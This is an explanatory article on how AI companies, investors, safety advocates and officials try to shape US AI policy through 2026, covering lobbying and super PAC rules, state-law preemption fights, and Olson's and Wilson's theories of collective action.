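# Industry Influence and Special-Interest Charges in AI Policy

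## The actors, the disputes and the terms

Industry influence on artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the effort of companies that build, supply or finance AI systems to shape the laws that apply to them. In the United States, this mostly means lobbyists meeting legislators, political committees buying campaign advertisements, and trade groups writing to regulators. Critics charge that this spending moves policy away from what the public wants. Others charge that the campaigners for AI safety rules are also a special interest, funded by a few rich donors or useful to a few companies. Testing either charge requires knowing who the parties are, what each could gain or lose, and which of their activities leave a record.

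Much of the argument depends on how widely a stake is spread. An interest in a policy is concentrated when a few actors each have much to gain or lose from it, and diffuse when many people each have little to gain or lose, even if the total is large. A chipmaker that could lose the Chinese market has a concentrated interest in export rules, while households whose electricity bills might rise a little because of new data centres have a diffuse interest in how fast companies build them.

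### The parties and their stakes

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, it had to list its risks for investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. One is a catastrophe too large for the insurance industry to cover. Another is the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, but Anthropic feared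 that commercial customers would leave too. It also told investors that its positions on regulation could bring "political backlash", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Lawyers draft such lists to protect a company from lawsuits, so the list is a poor guide to how likely each loss is. It does show that officials can hurt even a developer that asks for regulation.

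Large technology firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta build or sell AI among other products, and their policy interests range from copyright to the siting of data centres. Nearly all of them depend on chips from Nvidia, which gains when people train or run more models and when it may sell in more countries. Investors gain when the companies they own grow. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and it holds a stake in OpenAI.

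Some concentrated interests want tighter rules for AI companies, so the disputes are not simply between industry and the public, even leaving safety groups aside. Record labels, songwriters and academic publishers own works that developers use for training, and they lobby to keep copyright strong. Bloomberg Government found in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that one songwriters' society paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did in 2025.

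Safety advocates are organisations and individuals who press for rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Two of the groups active in Washington are Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, whose leaders are quoted in Head Topics' *Congress moves to scrutinize Nvidia, AI safety after midterms shift Washington mood*. Safety advocates say they want to lower the risk of catastrophe. Like any advocacy group, they also have a stake in donations, salaries, standing with legislators, and perhaps posts in the agencies they help to create. Civil-rights, consumer and labour groups want protection from already familiar harms such as biased decisions about jobs or loans, surveillance at work, lost employment, and misuse of personal data. These groups often side with safety advocates against federal limits on state law, but for their own reasons. The Electronic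 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), for instance, worries that such limits would remove privacy protections.

Officials have stakes as well. The Trump White House wants growth and a lead over China, and its AI adviser David Sacks has blamed "50 different state regulatory regimes" for threatening both, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). State legislators want their own laws to survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) passes on the detail that some incoming committee leaders in Congress lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take business from their committees. Voters have a diffuse interest in jobs, power bills, children's safety and any risk of disaster. Many tell pollsters that they want more regulation, but the issue's salience, meaning how much it weighs in their choice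 of candidate, is a separate matter.

### How influence works in the United States

Lobbying means contacting officials on a client's behalf to influence what they do. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, federal law counts a person as a lobbyist if the client pays for the work, the work includes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time spent on that client over three months. Small operations need not register. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* lists the thresholds as $3,500 a quarter for a lobbying firm's income from one client and $16,000 a quarter for an organisation's in-house lobbying expenses. Everyone else reports each quarter. Gross (2025) explained in a compliance briefing that the reported total includes staff pay, overhead, consultants' fees, travel and the part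 of trade-association dues that goes to lobbying. Filers need not divide the total by issue, so a company's figure may combine lobbying on AI with lobbying on taxes and trade. The reports do not cover advice on strategy or messaging. Bloomberg Government describes a defence start-up that pays a large lobbying firm for help with its AI message, although the firm has not registered to lobby for it.

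Election spending follows different rules. An ordinary company PAC (political action committee) collects voluntary contributions from employees and gives them to candidates. Anthropic formed one in April 2026, and the law caps each employee's contribution at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A super PAC may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, but it may raise and spend unlimited amounts on its own advertisements. Companies, unions and individuals can contribute to a super PAC, but foreign nationals and federal contractors cannot, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The ban on contractors matters to any AI company that sells to the government.

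Super PACs must name their donors. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" nonprofit, generally does not have to disclose its donors publicly. It may lobby as its main activity and do some election work, as long as that work is not its main activity, according to the IRS. Charities under section 501(c)(3) face much tighter limits. They may not campaign at all, and they may lobby only as a small part of their work. Those that choose a numerical test pay a 25% tax on lobbying beyond a sliding allowance that never exceeds $1 million a year, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. An advocacy network therefore often has a charity for research, a 501(c)(4) for lobbying and a super PAC for elections. When the 501(c)(4) gives to the super PAC, the public filing names the nonprofit but not its donors.

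Both of the main AI election networks of 2026 combine super PACs and nonprofits. Leading the Future is a super PAC with an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. Public First Action is a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs.

Public comments are the cheapest way to try to influence a rule. Before making a rule, an agency normally publishes a draft and invites anyone to comment. It has to respond to serious objections, but it does not count comments as votes. An agency can also invite comments after a rule takes effect. A chip-export rule of November 2026 took effect at once and gave companies about 60 days to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks*.

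### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than Congress did, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws, as the federal minimum wage does. A moratorium is harsher than either, since it stops states from regulating without setting federal rules instead. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium in 2025, and his colleagues voted almost unanimously to remove it from a budget bill. The main objection was that "you can't preempt something with nothing," as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute put it in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).

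Only Congress can write a preemptive statute, but a president can hinder state laws by other means. In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws and made some federal broadband money depend on a state's AI rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then proposed a statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides state laws that conflict with it. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*.

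Companies argue that fifty sets of rules raise costs and burden small firms most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made that case in a December 2026 debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states act because Congress has not, and that even a three-year freeze is too long for a technology that changes this fast. EPIC's director, Butler (2025), wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing laws. The dispute is partly about how much it costs to comply with differing laws and partly about what Congress would offer in exchange.

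### Disputes inside the industry

Donors linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, are on opposing sides over state AI law. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are the main funders of Leading the Future, which wants a single national approach. In February 2026, Anthropic pledged $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First Action opposes federal freezes on state law that come without adequate federal safeguards. Reporters often treat this as OpenAI against Anthropic. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report that discloses Anthropic's financial support for NPR, quotes a critic who sees it as corporate rivalry. The comparison is loose because Anthropic gave as a company,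 whereas the money on the other side came from OpenAI's president and one of its investors.

Companies divide differently over chip exports. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made chipmakers certify that American demand was satisfied before they shipped advanced processors to China. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy those processors in bulk, supported it, as did Anthropic, while Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared chip sales to China with arming hostile states, although Nvidia supplies Anthropic's computing power and had announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in the company, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos*. His remarks look like conviction at some commercial risk, but they are also consistent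 with self-interest, because tighter controls slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Another dispute concerns open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and 21 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models. The signatories conceded that a developer cannot recall weights after release. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) suggested that a company's business model helps to predict its position, because chip sellers want more models in the world and sellers of closed models want fewer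 free rivals. This explanation fits Nvidia and Anthropic but fits Google and OpenAI poorly, since both signed while selling mostly closed models.

The camps agree on some questions. Representative Sam Liccardo of California told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

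- March 22, 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 30, 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement that ranks AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government.
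- May 17, 2024: Colorado enacts a law against discrimination by AI systems in high-stakes decisions.
- August 1, 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 29, 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
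- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- December 2025: The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.
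- February 12, 2026: Anthropic announces its gift to Public First Action.
- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that it finds too burdensome.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado replaces its 2024 law with a narrower one.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft federal AI bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about model development.
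- June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts exports of two Anthropic models, then lifts the limits.
- June 23, 2026: Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, loses a congressional primary in New York.
- July 1, 2026: The FTC votes to seek comment on its preemption statement.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, on catastrophic risk.
- July 24, 2026: Technology companies publish the open-weights letter.
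- October 26, 2026: Anthropic's share prospectus becomes public.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- November 16, 2026: The Commerce Department tightens rules on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres.
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading; Trahan proposes floor preemption for the FRONTIER Act.
- November 23, 2026: Nvidia's board reinstates Jensen Huang as chief executive, 11 days after a resignation amid a scandal over alleged Chinese intelligence ties.
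- December 3, 2026: Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee.

### The charges as testable claims

The special-interest charge is the accusation that a group claiming to speak for the public serves a narrow interest. Critics usually present this charge against safety advocates as a single accusation, but it contains four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

The funding claim is that a few rich donors pay for AI safety advocacy. Grant databases and tax filings can largely settle whether this is true, except where money passes through 501(c)(4) groups. Proof would show that the advocacy depends on those donors, but not why they give.

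The profit claim is that donors or advocates make money from the rules they seek. To support it, one must show that they have a financial stake and explain how the rule would bring them a gain after subtracting what it costs them. Anthropic is an obvious case to examine because it funds the campaign for regulation and sells the regulated product. Smaller cases deserve the same check. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive market of independent AI auditors, an idea Fathom had developed. This is evidence of profit only if Fathom, its staff or its donors stand to earn money in that market.

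Others allege that advocates take the positions leading AI companies want. Testing this company-line claim means comparing positions dispute by dispute, but the splits described above make it hard to define what the companies want. An advocate who defends state laws, for example, agrees with Anthropic and opposes the funders of Leading the Future. Even when an advocate and a company agree, their agreement doesn't show who persuaded whom.

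The last claim, the manufactured-worry claim, is that a campaign produced public concern about AI. If so, worry should rise after the campaign's messages and among the people who received them. Other explanations must also be ruled out. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points to two, a backlash against data centres and a series of AI-enabled hacks.

The matching charge against industry is that its spending moves policy away from what the public wants. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign-finance watchdog, told Scripps News, in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, that the spending "is absolutely working". Critics' wording is sometimes too strong. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* calls the super PAC money "dark", a word that fits the affiliated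 nonprofits better, since super PACs disclose their donors. To prove the charge, critics must show what the public wants, how policy departs from it, and that company money caused the gap. Causation is the hardest to prove because opponents of regulation can often win by stopping a bill, and that bill might equally have failed in Congress because of party conflict, a crowded calendar or honest disagreement about its contents.

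## Why concentrated interests are expected to win: the theory of collective action

Even without looking at what AI companies spend, there is reason to expect them to outmatch the public in politics. The economist Vilfredo Pareto gave an early version of the argument when he discussed tariffs. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, that person will work hard for it, the thousand will resist weakly, and the measure will probably pass.

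For much of the twentieth century, many political scientists treated policy as roughly the sum of the pressures from every interested group, each weighted by its size and the strength of its feelings (Russell Hardin, *The Free Rider Problem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, a very large public that mildly favored AI regulation could outweigh a handful of companies. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) objected that people who would all gain from a result may each have no reason to work for it.

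### Olson's argument

The argument starts from a benefit that nobody can withhold from any member of the group that wants it. Laws mostly produce benefits of this kind. If Congress rejects a bill that would make AI developers pay for harm, every developer escapes the liability, including those that spent nothing to defeat it. If the bill passes, it protects even people who never wrote a letter supporting it. Members of both groups would therefore rather free ride, which means enjoying the result without contributing to it.

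Olson then worked out when one member would pay regardless. Call the value of the result to the whole group V, the cost of getting it C, and one member's fraction of the group's gain F. That member receives F × V, so paying the entire bill is worthwhile if F × V is greater than C. Rearranged, the condition is:

F > C / V

A company that would receive a quarter of its industry's gain will pay alone if that gain is more than four times the cost, but a citizen who would receive one hundred-millionth of the public's gain will do so only if that gain is more than a hundred million times the cost.

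Even a member who does pay will buy less of the benefit than would be best for the group. If T is the amount of the benefit, such as the number of clauses lobbyists remove from a bill, the member stops when F × dV/dT = dC/dT, because beyond that point its fraction F of the extra gain no longer covers the extra cost. The group would do best if the member continued until dV/dT = dC/dT. Once the member with the largest stake has stopped, the others have no reason to add anything, because their fractions are smaller. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The biggest spender in an industry may therefore simply be the firm with the most at stake, paying for a benefit that the other firms share.

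Olson sorted groups by how they fare under this condition. A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough to pay the full cost. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice when one of them fails to contribute, so a bargain is possible but not certain. In a latent group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, and a shared interest alone is not enough to make the group act. Larger groups are at a disadvantage because each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, a few members acting together are less likely to gain enough to cover the cost, and the group costs more to organise.

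Some latent groups do act, which Olson explains by selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its help in malpractice suits and its technical journal, and their dues supported a powerful lobby as a by-product. Unions relied heavily on compulsory membership. Social pressure can also serve as a selective incentive, though mainly in groups small enough for people to know one another.

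Industries often need no such help because they contain so few firms. Olson found that 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a federal lobbying index from the late 1940s represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The advantage belongs to a particular industry on a question that matters especially to it, rather than to business as a whole, which is itself a latent group. Olson noted that about 5% of the National Association of Manufacturers' members supplied half its money, and that its support for a cause was sometimes regarded as the "kiss of death". The advantage is greatest for a single firm with an interest no other firm shares, because free-riding is then impossible. Nvidia's interest in selling its chips to China comes close to this.

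### A worked example

Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost five firms $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 260 million adults. The firms would lose $10 billion in total, and the public would gain $26 billion. Suppose also that a $50 million campaign by either side would shift the rule's chance of passing by 5 percentage points.

A 5-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing $2 billion is worth $100 million to one firm. That firm can pay for the entire $50 million campaign and still come out $50 million ahead, even if its four competitors contribute nothing. The industry's expected gain is $500 million, so in Olson's terms F, the firm's share of the gain, is 0.2, and C/V, the campaign's cost divided by the total gain, is 0.1. Because F exceeds C/V, the five firms are a privileged group.

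The same sum spent in favour of the rule would bring the public an expected $1.3 billion, 26 times its cost. If all adults split the cost equally, each would pay about 19 cents for an expected gain of $5. But each adult can decide only on their own gift, and a $20 gift pays for one 2.5-millionth of the campaign. If influence rises in proportion to money, that gift improves the rule's chances by two in a hundred million, and the giver's expected return is $0.000002.

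A bigger personal stake hardly changes this, because the rule would have to be worth $1 billion to the person giving for the $20 gift to pay for itself. Olson allowed that a member of a large group might rationally contribute to a utopian cause, because even a minute share of an infinite benefit can exceed the cost. Safety advocates can't easily apply the same reasoning to a threat of extinction, because few people would pay anywhere near $1 billion for their own safety, even if they take the threat seriously. A person who gives to prevent an AI catastrophe is probably giving for other people's sake as well.

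Philanthropy can overcome the collective action problem when donors value gains to other people. The $20 gift returns almost nothing to the giver but produces an expected gain of $520 across all adults, and a $50 million gift produces $1.3 billion. Either gift is worthwhile to a donor who values a dollar to a stranger at more than about 4 cents of their own money, since 50 divided by 1,300 is 3.8%.

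Olson was more pessimistic about unselfish people. He compared someone who makes an imperceptible contribution to a man fighting a flood with a pail, and thought a rational altruist would find a more useful way to help. The comparison works if an effect too small to notice counts as nothing, but not if a small chance of a large benefit counts in proportion to its probability, as it does in the example. A campaign still needs staff and lawyers before it can influence anyone, so someone giving $20, unlike the rich donor, has to trust that millions of others will give too.

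The donor's investments also affect the threshold. If the $50 million donor also owned a tenth of one of the five firms, supporting the rule would add $10 million in expected losses, and the threshold would rise to 4.6%. If the donor instead owned shares in a company that would profit from the rule, the threshold would fall. A big enough holding would make the gift pay for itself, and the gift would then not be evidence of the donor's concern for strangers.

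The results depend on the assumed 5-point effect, which nobody could measure for a real campaign. If the effect were 2 points, the campaign would be worth only $40 million to a single firm, less than it costs, so the firms would have to split the cost to get their joint gain of $200 million. A rival campaign might also cancel the first one's effect, in which case both sides would have spent money without changing the odds. The example therefore helps explain who has a reason to spend, but it is much less useful for explaining who wins.

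Spreading the industry's loss also changes the result. If the $10 billion fell on 500 start-ups, each would lose $20 million, and a 5-point shift would be worth $1 million to each, so none would pay alone. But an investor who owned a fifth of each start-up would have $2 billion at stake, the same as a large firm in the original example. Venture capital can concentrate scattered stakes in this way, which may help explain why investors such as Andreessen Horowitz are so vocal on behalf of small companies.

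### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson mostly considered one group at a time. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson considered both the benefits and the costs of a policy, and asked whether people perceive each as narrowly concentrated or widely dispersed. The combinations produce four kinds of politics, and a teaching slide from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives an example of each.

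When benefits are concentrated and costs are dispersed, the result is client politics, as with river and harbour works that benefit one district at all taxpayers' expense. The beneficiaries organise and almost nobody opposes them. When benefits are dispersed and costs are concentrated, the result is entrepreneurial politics. Closing a tax loophole is an example, and it usually needs someone willing to rouse an inattentive public. When both are concentrated, as in telecommunications, the result is interest-group politics, in which organised interests fight each other. When both are dispersed, as with a general increase in welfare, the result is majoritarian politics, which depends more on what most voters think.

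AI proposals fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Proposal | Who would gain | Who would pay | Kind of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers liable for harm from their models | Possible victims, few of whom know they are at risk; trial lawyers | Developers and their insurers | Entrepreneurial, with some interest-group conflict |
| Make frontier developers report safety tests and incidents | The public; firms that sell audits | A few developers | Entrepreneurial |
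| Preempt state AI laws without new federal rules | Developers and their investors | Residents who lose protection; state officials who lose powers | Client, until state officials resist |
| Restrict exports of advanced chips | The public, if security improves; domestic chip buyers; developers with Chinese rivals | Nvidia and other chip sellers | Interest-group |
| Approve a large data centre | Its owner, landowners, construction workers | Electricity customers across the region; neighbours | Client across the region, interest-group near the site |

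None of the five is plainly majoritarian. A tax-funded programme to retrain workers in every industry would come closer.

A change in a bill's wording can move it from one category to another. Preemption that leaves nothing in place of state law benefits developers and spreads the burden across the public. If the bill also imposes strict federal duties, developers carry the burden of protecting the public, and the politics would look more like those of safety reporting. Geography can also concentrate burdens. Higher power bills from a data centre are spread across many customers, but its neighbours face the noise, the construction traffic and perhaps a fall in the value of their homes. They are few, they know one another, and they can attend the same council meeting. Olson's theory therefore offers an explanation for local protests against data centres that doesn't depend on how dangerous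 people think AI is.

Export controls are the hardest policy to describe as a contest between industry and the public. Their security benefits are spread across the public, but the GAIN AI Act also gave big American chip buyers a concentrated interest in supporting it. Anyone who concludes that "industry" won or lost on chip exports would therefore have to specify which part of the industry.

Wilson meant the typology partly as an answer to the belief that special interests always prevail. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*, entrepreneurial politics proved unexpectedly powerful in the United States between 1966 and 1994. In the late 1970s Wilson sent students to study how government agencies set and enforced their rules. Contemporary Thinkers says he wanted to test economists' theories of regulation, above all the capture theory associated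 with George Stigler, which he considered misguided. He developed the typology more fully in the resulting book, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

### Does size really defeat a large group?

Sociologists objected to Olson's theory on empirical grounds. Women and Black Americans have built far larger movements than much smaller groups have, and researchers found that campus demonstrations in the 1960s were more common at larger universities. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) traced the discrepancy to a question Olson had left in a footnote, whether a benefit costs more to provide when more people share it.

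Olson's conclusion that larger groups have more trouble providing shared goods sometimes holds. Suppose each member of a university department can buy a $500 computer terminal for everyone's use, and half the members want to work at any moment. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty, so the same purchase improves the buyer's own access only a tenth as much in the larger department. Lobbying is different because other beneficiaries do not reduce the campaigner's own gain. Winning a tax loophole may take the same effort whether it benefits one company or a thousand, and campaigning for a pollution law takes no more effort because strangers will also breathe the air. A large group also has more members who might be willing to contribute.

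Oliver and Marwell illustrate this with numerical examples. In one, one person in a hundred has both the money and the interest to pay for the whole benefit. A group of ten then has roughly a 10% chance of containing such a person, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to contain one. In another example, people who would give $5 on average want to buy a $125 software package. If everyone would give exactly $5, it takes 25 contributors. If a minority would give much more, the 15 most generous people in a group of 100 can cover the price, as can the seven most generous in a group of 10,000, so a larger group can get by with fewer contributors. Hardin had already proved part of this result, that the "efficacious subgroup" that can act for everyone is smaller when members differ more.

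The result alone does not help the citizens in the worked example, because each would gain the same $100 and nobody would spend $50 million to protect that, however large the group. Oliver and Marwell accept that group size makes no difference if the price is beyond every member's means or interest. Variety does help, and adults differ enormously in wealth and in how much they care about strangers. Oliver and Marwell's model allows altruism to count towards what a person would give, so a rich philanthropist could act for the rest.

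Olson had considered a large group in which one member pays for everyone. He thought this possibility trivial in practice, and added that the group would get only a minute fraction of the amount worth buying. The second point is stronger than the first. If one donor funds a $50 million campaign worth $1.3 billion to the public, further campaigns might also be worth far more to the public than they cost, but the public could fund them only by finding more donors.

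### Patrons and entrepreneurs

Jack Walker, a political scientist who surveyed American interest groups in the early 1980s, asked how groups for diffuse causes had started. Most of the citizens' groups in his survey had received start-up money from outside their membership, from foundations, wealthy individuals, government agencies or existing organisations. He called these backers patrons. Many of the groups had avoided Olson's problem because they did not first have to persuade thousands of people to pay dues.

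In 1969, Robert Salisbury focused on the person who founds a group, whom he called an entrepreneur. The entrepreneur invests time and money in an organisation and offers members a service, companionship or the satisfaction of standing up for a belief in return for joining. The organisation lasts if members think the exchange is worthwhile and the entrepreneur makes a living or a career from it. Wanting to keep a job or win prestige is therefore a normal part of how groups get organised, for safety advocates as much as for consumer groups and trade associations.

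Politicians can play the same part from inside government. Hardin's example is Senator Howard Metzenbaum, who was neither poor nor a working union member but pressed for laws to help unions and the poor, and benefited if they voted to keep him in office. The economist Richard Wagner had made a related objection to Olson's book in 1966, arguing that unorganised consumers can still vote, so a politician may offer them a law to win their support. In a later appendix, Olson agreed that unorganised groups can get some consideration this way, but replied that special-interest laws show how much organisation still matters. Politicians also can't be sure of this reward, as Alex Bores's primary defeat illustrates.

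A trade association that ignores its members may lose their dues, but an advocacy group with one large donor can lose touch with the public it speaks for and still pay its bills. Such a group assigns staff to problems according to the donor's idea of the public interest. This does not make the donor's idea wrong, and companies also choose which of their interests to present as everyone's. The theory leads us to expect any campaign for a thinly spread benefit to rely on a few rich funders, whether the campaign is sincere, mistaken or self-serving.

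### Why diffuse interests sometimes win

The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull doubts that organisation is the main obstacle. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012) he examines policies on consumer protection, retailing, credit, medicines and farming in several countries, and argues that weak interests won more often than Olson's readers would expect. He thinks the hard part of politics is legitimacy, which means getting others to accept that a demand serves the public. In his account, legislators are initially suspicious of an industry that asks for help, while retirees, patients and consumers start with an advantage. These groups do well when activists, officials and some part of industry join in what he calls a legitimacy coalition.

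Trumbull's cases show that diffuse interests can win, but selected disputes cannot show how often they lose, because many of their losses never become disputes. Other well-known cases support Olson. By one estimate from the 1990s, American sugar import quotas supported 2,261 jobs while making the country worse off by $1.162 billion, or more than $500,000 per job. Susanne Lohmann, who discusses the sugar case, offers another explanation for such policies. She argues that voters judge politicians most closely on matters that affect them personally, so a politician who pleases sugar growers gains their support and loses almost none from shoppers, who do not notice. On her account, concentrated interests can win without outspending anyone, so even a complete record of lobbying spending would miss part of their advantage.

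If industry needs public legitimacy, companies have a reason to look for respectable allies, and advocates have a reason to welcome companies. When a safety group and a developer both support an AI law that passes, Trumbull's theory and the special-interest charge can both fit the facts. The contents of the law, and what each party gave up to get it, are better evidence than their joint support.

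Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business has more influence over issues that get little public attention. Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter a great deal to company managers but bore nearly everyone else. Political parties largely left these rules to officials and expert committees, where managers could use their lobbying capacity and politicians' deference to their expertise. When an issue gets more public attention, as executive pay has, politicians can gain by defying business, and technical knowledge gives managers less influence.

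For AI, this implies that companies should have more influence over how a law defines a "frontier model" than over whether children may use companion chatbots, since few voters will ever have a view on the definition. It also implies that a large advertising campaign may harm the companies that pay for it if it draws public attention to AI, although advertisements about other subjects could avoid that risk. The managers Culpepper studied relied little on campaign donations, so looking only at election money would miss the kind of influence he thought most important. Judging whether voters now care enough about AI to take it out of quiet politics requires survey and election evidence.

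### The race between developers is a different problem

Writers on AI safety often use "collective action problem" to describe competition among developers rather than lobbying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure among the factors that worsen other AI risks, because it pushes developers to release systems before testing them adequately. The developers in such a race may be the same five firms that lobby together so easily. They can cooperate on lobbying yet fail to hold back releases for adequate testing because the two tasks require different things of them.

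The philosopher Garrett Cullity, in a newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, distinguishes cases where people must contribute resources from cases where they must restrain themselves. Lobbying requires contributions, and one firm can spend enough to secure the benefit for all of them. A safer pace of development requires restraint, and a firm that holds back alone may only lose customers to its rivals. Olson similarly distinguished groups that share a political benefit from groups that compete in a market. Members of a lobbying group have no reason to drive others out, and the group can usually succeed without a few of them. Firms that want to limit competition usually need every firm to take part, and any one of them can profit by holding out.

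Suppose two developers can each test a new model for six months or release it at once. If both test, each earns 10. If both rush, each earns 6, because accidents frighten customers away. If only one rushes, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Rushing earns a developer 4 more whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 6 instead of 10. A law that fines any developer more than 4 for skipping the tests makes testing the better choice for each, so both earn 10, even though neither wanted to test alone.

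John Stuart Mill applied the same reasoning to working hours in 1848. He supposed that every worker might prefer a nine-hour day for all to a ten-hour one, but that while most people worked nine hours, each would gain by working a tenth, so only a law could give them the shorter day. An AI company that asks for mandatory testing but declines to slow down by itself could be in the same position. Its request might be both sincere and profitable, even if the rule hurt no competitor more than the company itself.

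That defence works only if the firms themselves are worse off when all of them rush. Cullity notes that old, rich people who burn fossil fuels today mostly harm others, so they have no shared interest in restraint. If the harm from rushed AI models fell mainly on the public, developers would likewise have little reason to want a binding rule, and the conflict would be the ordinary one between an industry and everyone else. A double rush could also be so disastrous that each firm earned only 1, in which case a developer facing a reckless rival would rather test and take its 2. Game theorists call this chicken, and the advantage goes to whichever firm can convince the other that it will never yield.

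Cooperation does not always require law. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) recalls the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that people who deal with each other repeatedly, and can talk, often sustain cooperation that a one-off model would rule out. A handful of frontier developers deal with each other repeatedly, but they cannot easily observe one another's internal testing, and an agreement between competitors to delay products could raise antitrust problems. A national law leaves foreign rivals free to continue, which helps explain why some supporters of domestic safety rules also want export controls.

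### Predictions

Olson took care to make his theory falsifiable. He refused to define every group that succeeded as "small", since that would have made the theory true by definition. He also named a result that would tend to refute it: the National Farmers Organization keeping farm prices up by persuading farmers to withhold their produce, without violence or any other selective incentive. Theories of AI politics also need to make predictions that could prove wrong, because it is easy to explain each industry victory by concentrated stakes and each defeat by an entrepreneur.

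1. A few large companies will account for most corporate spending on AI policy, and the biggest spenders will be those with the most to lose from the rules in question. Start-ups will depend on investors and trade associations. Heavy spending by many small firms acting separately would count against Olson.

2. AI safety groups will get most of their money from a small number of patrons. If dues and small gifts turned out to pay for most of the work, the public would have overcome free riding to a degree that Olson thought very unlikely.

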